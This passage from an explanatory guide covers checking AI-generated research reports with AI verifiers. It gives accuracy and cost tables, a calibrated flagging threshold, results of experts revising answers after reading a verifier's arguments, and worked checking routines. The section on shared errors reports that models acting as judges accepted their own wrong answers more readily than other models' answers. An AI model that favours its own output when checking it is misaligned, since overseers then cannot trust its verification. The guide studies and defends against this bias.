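| One claim at a time | 83.4% | $1.16 | $165 | 22% |
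| Groups of five | 77.9% | $0.30 | $43 | 36% |
| Groups of ten | 76.3% | $0.21 | $30 | 41% |
| One at a time, with GPT-5 | 87.2% | not reported | not reported | 19% |

Checking claims in groups of ten cuts the cost by over 80% and lowers accuracy by only 7 points. But it also lets through almost twice as many unsupported claims, which are the ones a reader most wants to catch, so it is better suited to a first pass than to a final check. Accepting every claim would have scored about 60% on this test, higher than four older fact-checking programs, which scored between 52.5% and 58.5%.

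The scores may overstate DeepFact-Eval's accuracy. Experts revised the answer key after reading the verifier's arguments, so some of its answers became part of the key. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this process can tune a benchmark to a verifier's way of reasoning. On two outside test sets, DeepFact-Eval's verdicts matched the existing labels 84.6% and 82.0% of the time, close to its score on Huang and colleagues' benchmark. The prices are from December 2025, and similar work should cost much less now.

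Verifiers often fail because they can't find the evidence. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) tested a verifier that could search again when unsure. It judged 47.6% of 63 real-world claims correctly with its own searches and 87.3% when given the right evidence. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), accuracy fell by 11 to 31 percentage points when verifiers had to find evidence in a full collection of documents. So a reader who wants to know whether a page supports a sentence should give the verifier both.

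Verifiers also differ in how strict they are. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, ran five verifiers on the same AI-written answers. The share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%, and the verifiers often disagreed about which ones. In a test with human labels, a small model called AttrScore accepted 90% of the good citations but caught only 54% of the bad ones. GPT-4o accepted only 46% of the good citations but caught 92% of the bad ones. A report's pass rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which verifier was used.

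To control how many bad citations get through, Goo and colleagues set the verifier's threshold with examples that people have labelled. The verifier gives each citation a score, and a low score means that the source probably doesn't support the claim. They take n citations known to be unsupported, sort their scores from lowest to highest, and use the score in position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

as the threshold, where α is the share of bad citations they are willing to miss. With 99 bad examples and α = 0.1, k is 90. Flagging every new citation that scores no higher than the 90th example catches a bad one at least 90% of the time. This holds only if the new bad citations resemble the labelled ones, and a weak verifier will also flag many good citations. It is a method for developers and large organisations, since few readers have 99 labelled mistakes to hand.

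### Experts judging a verifier's arguments

People and verifiers do better together than either does alone. In the study by Huang and colleagues, the specialists scored only 60.8% on the hidden test claims without help. The researchers then showed them an AI verifier's verdict and reasons wherever it disagreed with them. The specialists knew that the verifier could be wrong and changed their answers only if its evidence was stronger. Over three rounds, each with a better verifier, their accuracy rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%.

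The published breakdown below matches the first of these rounds.

| Specialist at first | Verifier | Specialist afterwards | Share of test claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 44.8% |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 22.4% |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 13.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 11.2% |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5.6% |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2.8% |

When a specialist was wrong and the verifier was right, the specialist accepted the correction 80% of the time. When the specialist was right and the verifier was wrong, the verifier misled the specialist only 17% of the time. But when both were wrong, the specialist never corrected its error.

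The method worked partly because the specialists and the verifier made different mistakes. The specialists were wrong on 39.2% of the claims and the verifier on 27.3%. Both were wrong on the same 11.2% of claims, close to the 10.7% expected if their errors were unrelated.

The study had no group that rechecked the claims without AI help, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra time. The specialists also had expertise and a financial reason to be careful, while other users may drift into agreeing with the AI. According to MIT News, about a fifth of participants in an experiment on checking news with chatbots gradually stopped relying on themselves and passively accepted the AI's guidance. A sensible precaution is to write down a verdict before reading the verifier's, as the specialists did.

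### Errors that the writer and verifier share

Asking the tool that wrote a report whether the report is correct is a weak check, because an AI verifier is less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the writer. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to medical questions about images without knowing which model had written them. Each was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than those of other models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models also tend to make the same errors, especially if the models are accurate or come from the same developer.

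A verifier that uses a different model may still miss the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different type of AI judge and found that the two types were often wrong in the same places. But *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found much less overlap on deep-research tasks. On average, any two of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 shared only 16.1% of their errors. The tasks and measures differ, so these results don't establish how independent two current models are. A verifier from another developer is probably worth using, but agreement between two models doesn't count as independent confirmation.

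The writer and verifier can also share bad evidence. In an example from *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026), an AI assistant searched an archive for documents from 1920. The search tool listed the first 20 of 4,772 matches, and the assistant reported that there were exactly 20. Verifiers that saw the same output rejected this answer when the output included a clear notice that the list was incomplete. Without such a notice, a verifier has no more reason than the writer to doubt the answer. It might notice the mistake if it opened the archive and ran the search again.

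Reports may become harder to verify as the models that write them improve. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that verifiers had more trouble spotting wrong answers from stronger models, whose reasoning was consistent even when it started from a mistake. Weaker models often contradicted themselves, which made their errors easier to catch. Checks that don't depend on how convincing the text is, such as finding the original passage or searching a different index, should be less affected.

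### A routine for two reports

Suppose the homeowner wants to know only whether it's worth inviting installers to quote. A mistake would waste an afternoon, so about half an hour of checking is enough:

1. Choose the three claims that matter most: the rebate, its conditions and the yearly saving. Open each source, find the passage, and check its date and which homes it covers.
2. Look up who published the figure for the yearly saving.
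3. Ask the tool the opposite question in a new conversation and read the main objections.
4. Telephone the utility to confirm the rebate and ask whether there are any others.

The call checks for omissions and could reveal a rebate that neither report mentions. The homeowner can skip the random sample because most of the other claims don't affect the decision, and ten checks that found no errors would still be consistent with an error rate of 26%.

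Suppose a housing association is deciding whether to spend $6 million on heat pumps for 400 flats. Its report has 142 statements, and the decision depends on 12 of them. The times below are assumptions.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Run a link checker and open the unknown links by hand | 0.5 hours |
| Check the 12 decisive claims against their sources and look for an independent second source | 5 hours |
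| Check a random 30 of the other 130 statements | 5 hours |
| Run an AI verifier from another developer on the remaining 100 and review what it flags | 3 hours |
| Have someone who hasn't read the report search separately, then estimate what is missing | 6 hours |
| Ask the question both ways, find each side's best source and look up who funded it | 2 hours |

Suppose the sample of 30 contains two errors. That suggests an error rate of about 7%, so around seven of the remaining 100 statements are probably wrong. If the verifier performs as DeepFact-Eval did when checking one claim at a time, it will flag five or six of these, along with about 11 sound statements, for $116. Reviewing the 16 or 17 flagged statements would take less than three hours, while checking all 100 by hand would take nearly 17 hours. One or two errors would probably remain, but not among the 12 claims that staff had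 already checked.

The separate search may matter more than the other checks, because one field trial in similar flats could change the estimated saving more than every correction to the report's sentences. If the search finds 20 sources and 12 of them are among the report's 30, about a dozen more are probably missing from both. Staff should then follow the reference lists of the best papers and ask another landlord that has installed heat pumps.

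Before it starts checking, the association should decide what result would make it give up on the report. For example, if three of the 12 decisive claims fail, staff could stop, keep the report as a reading list and write their own from the sources.
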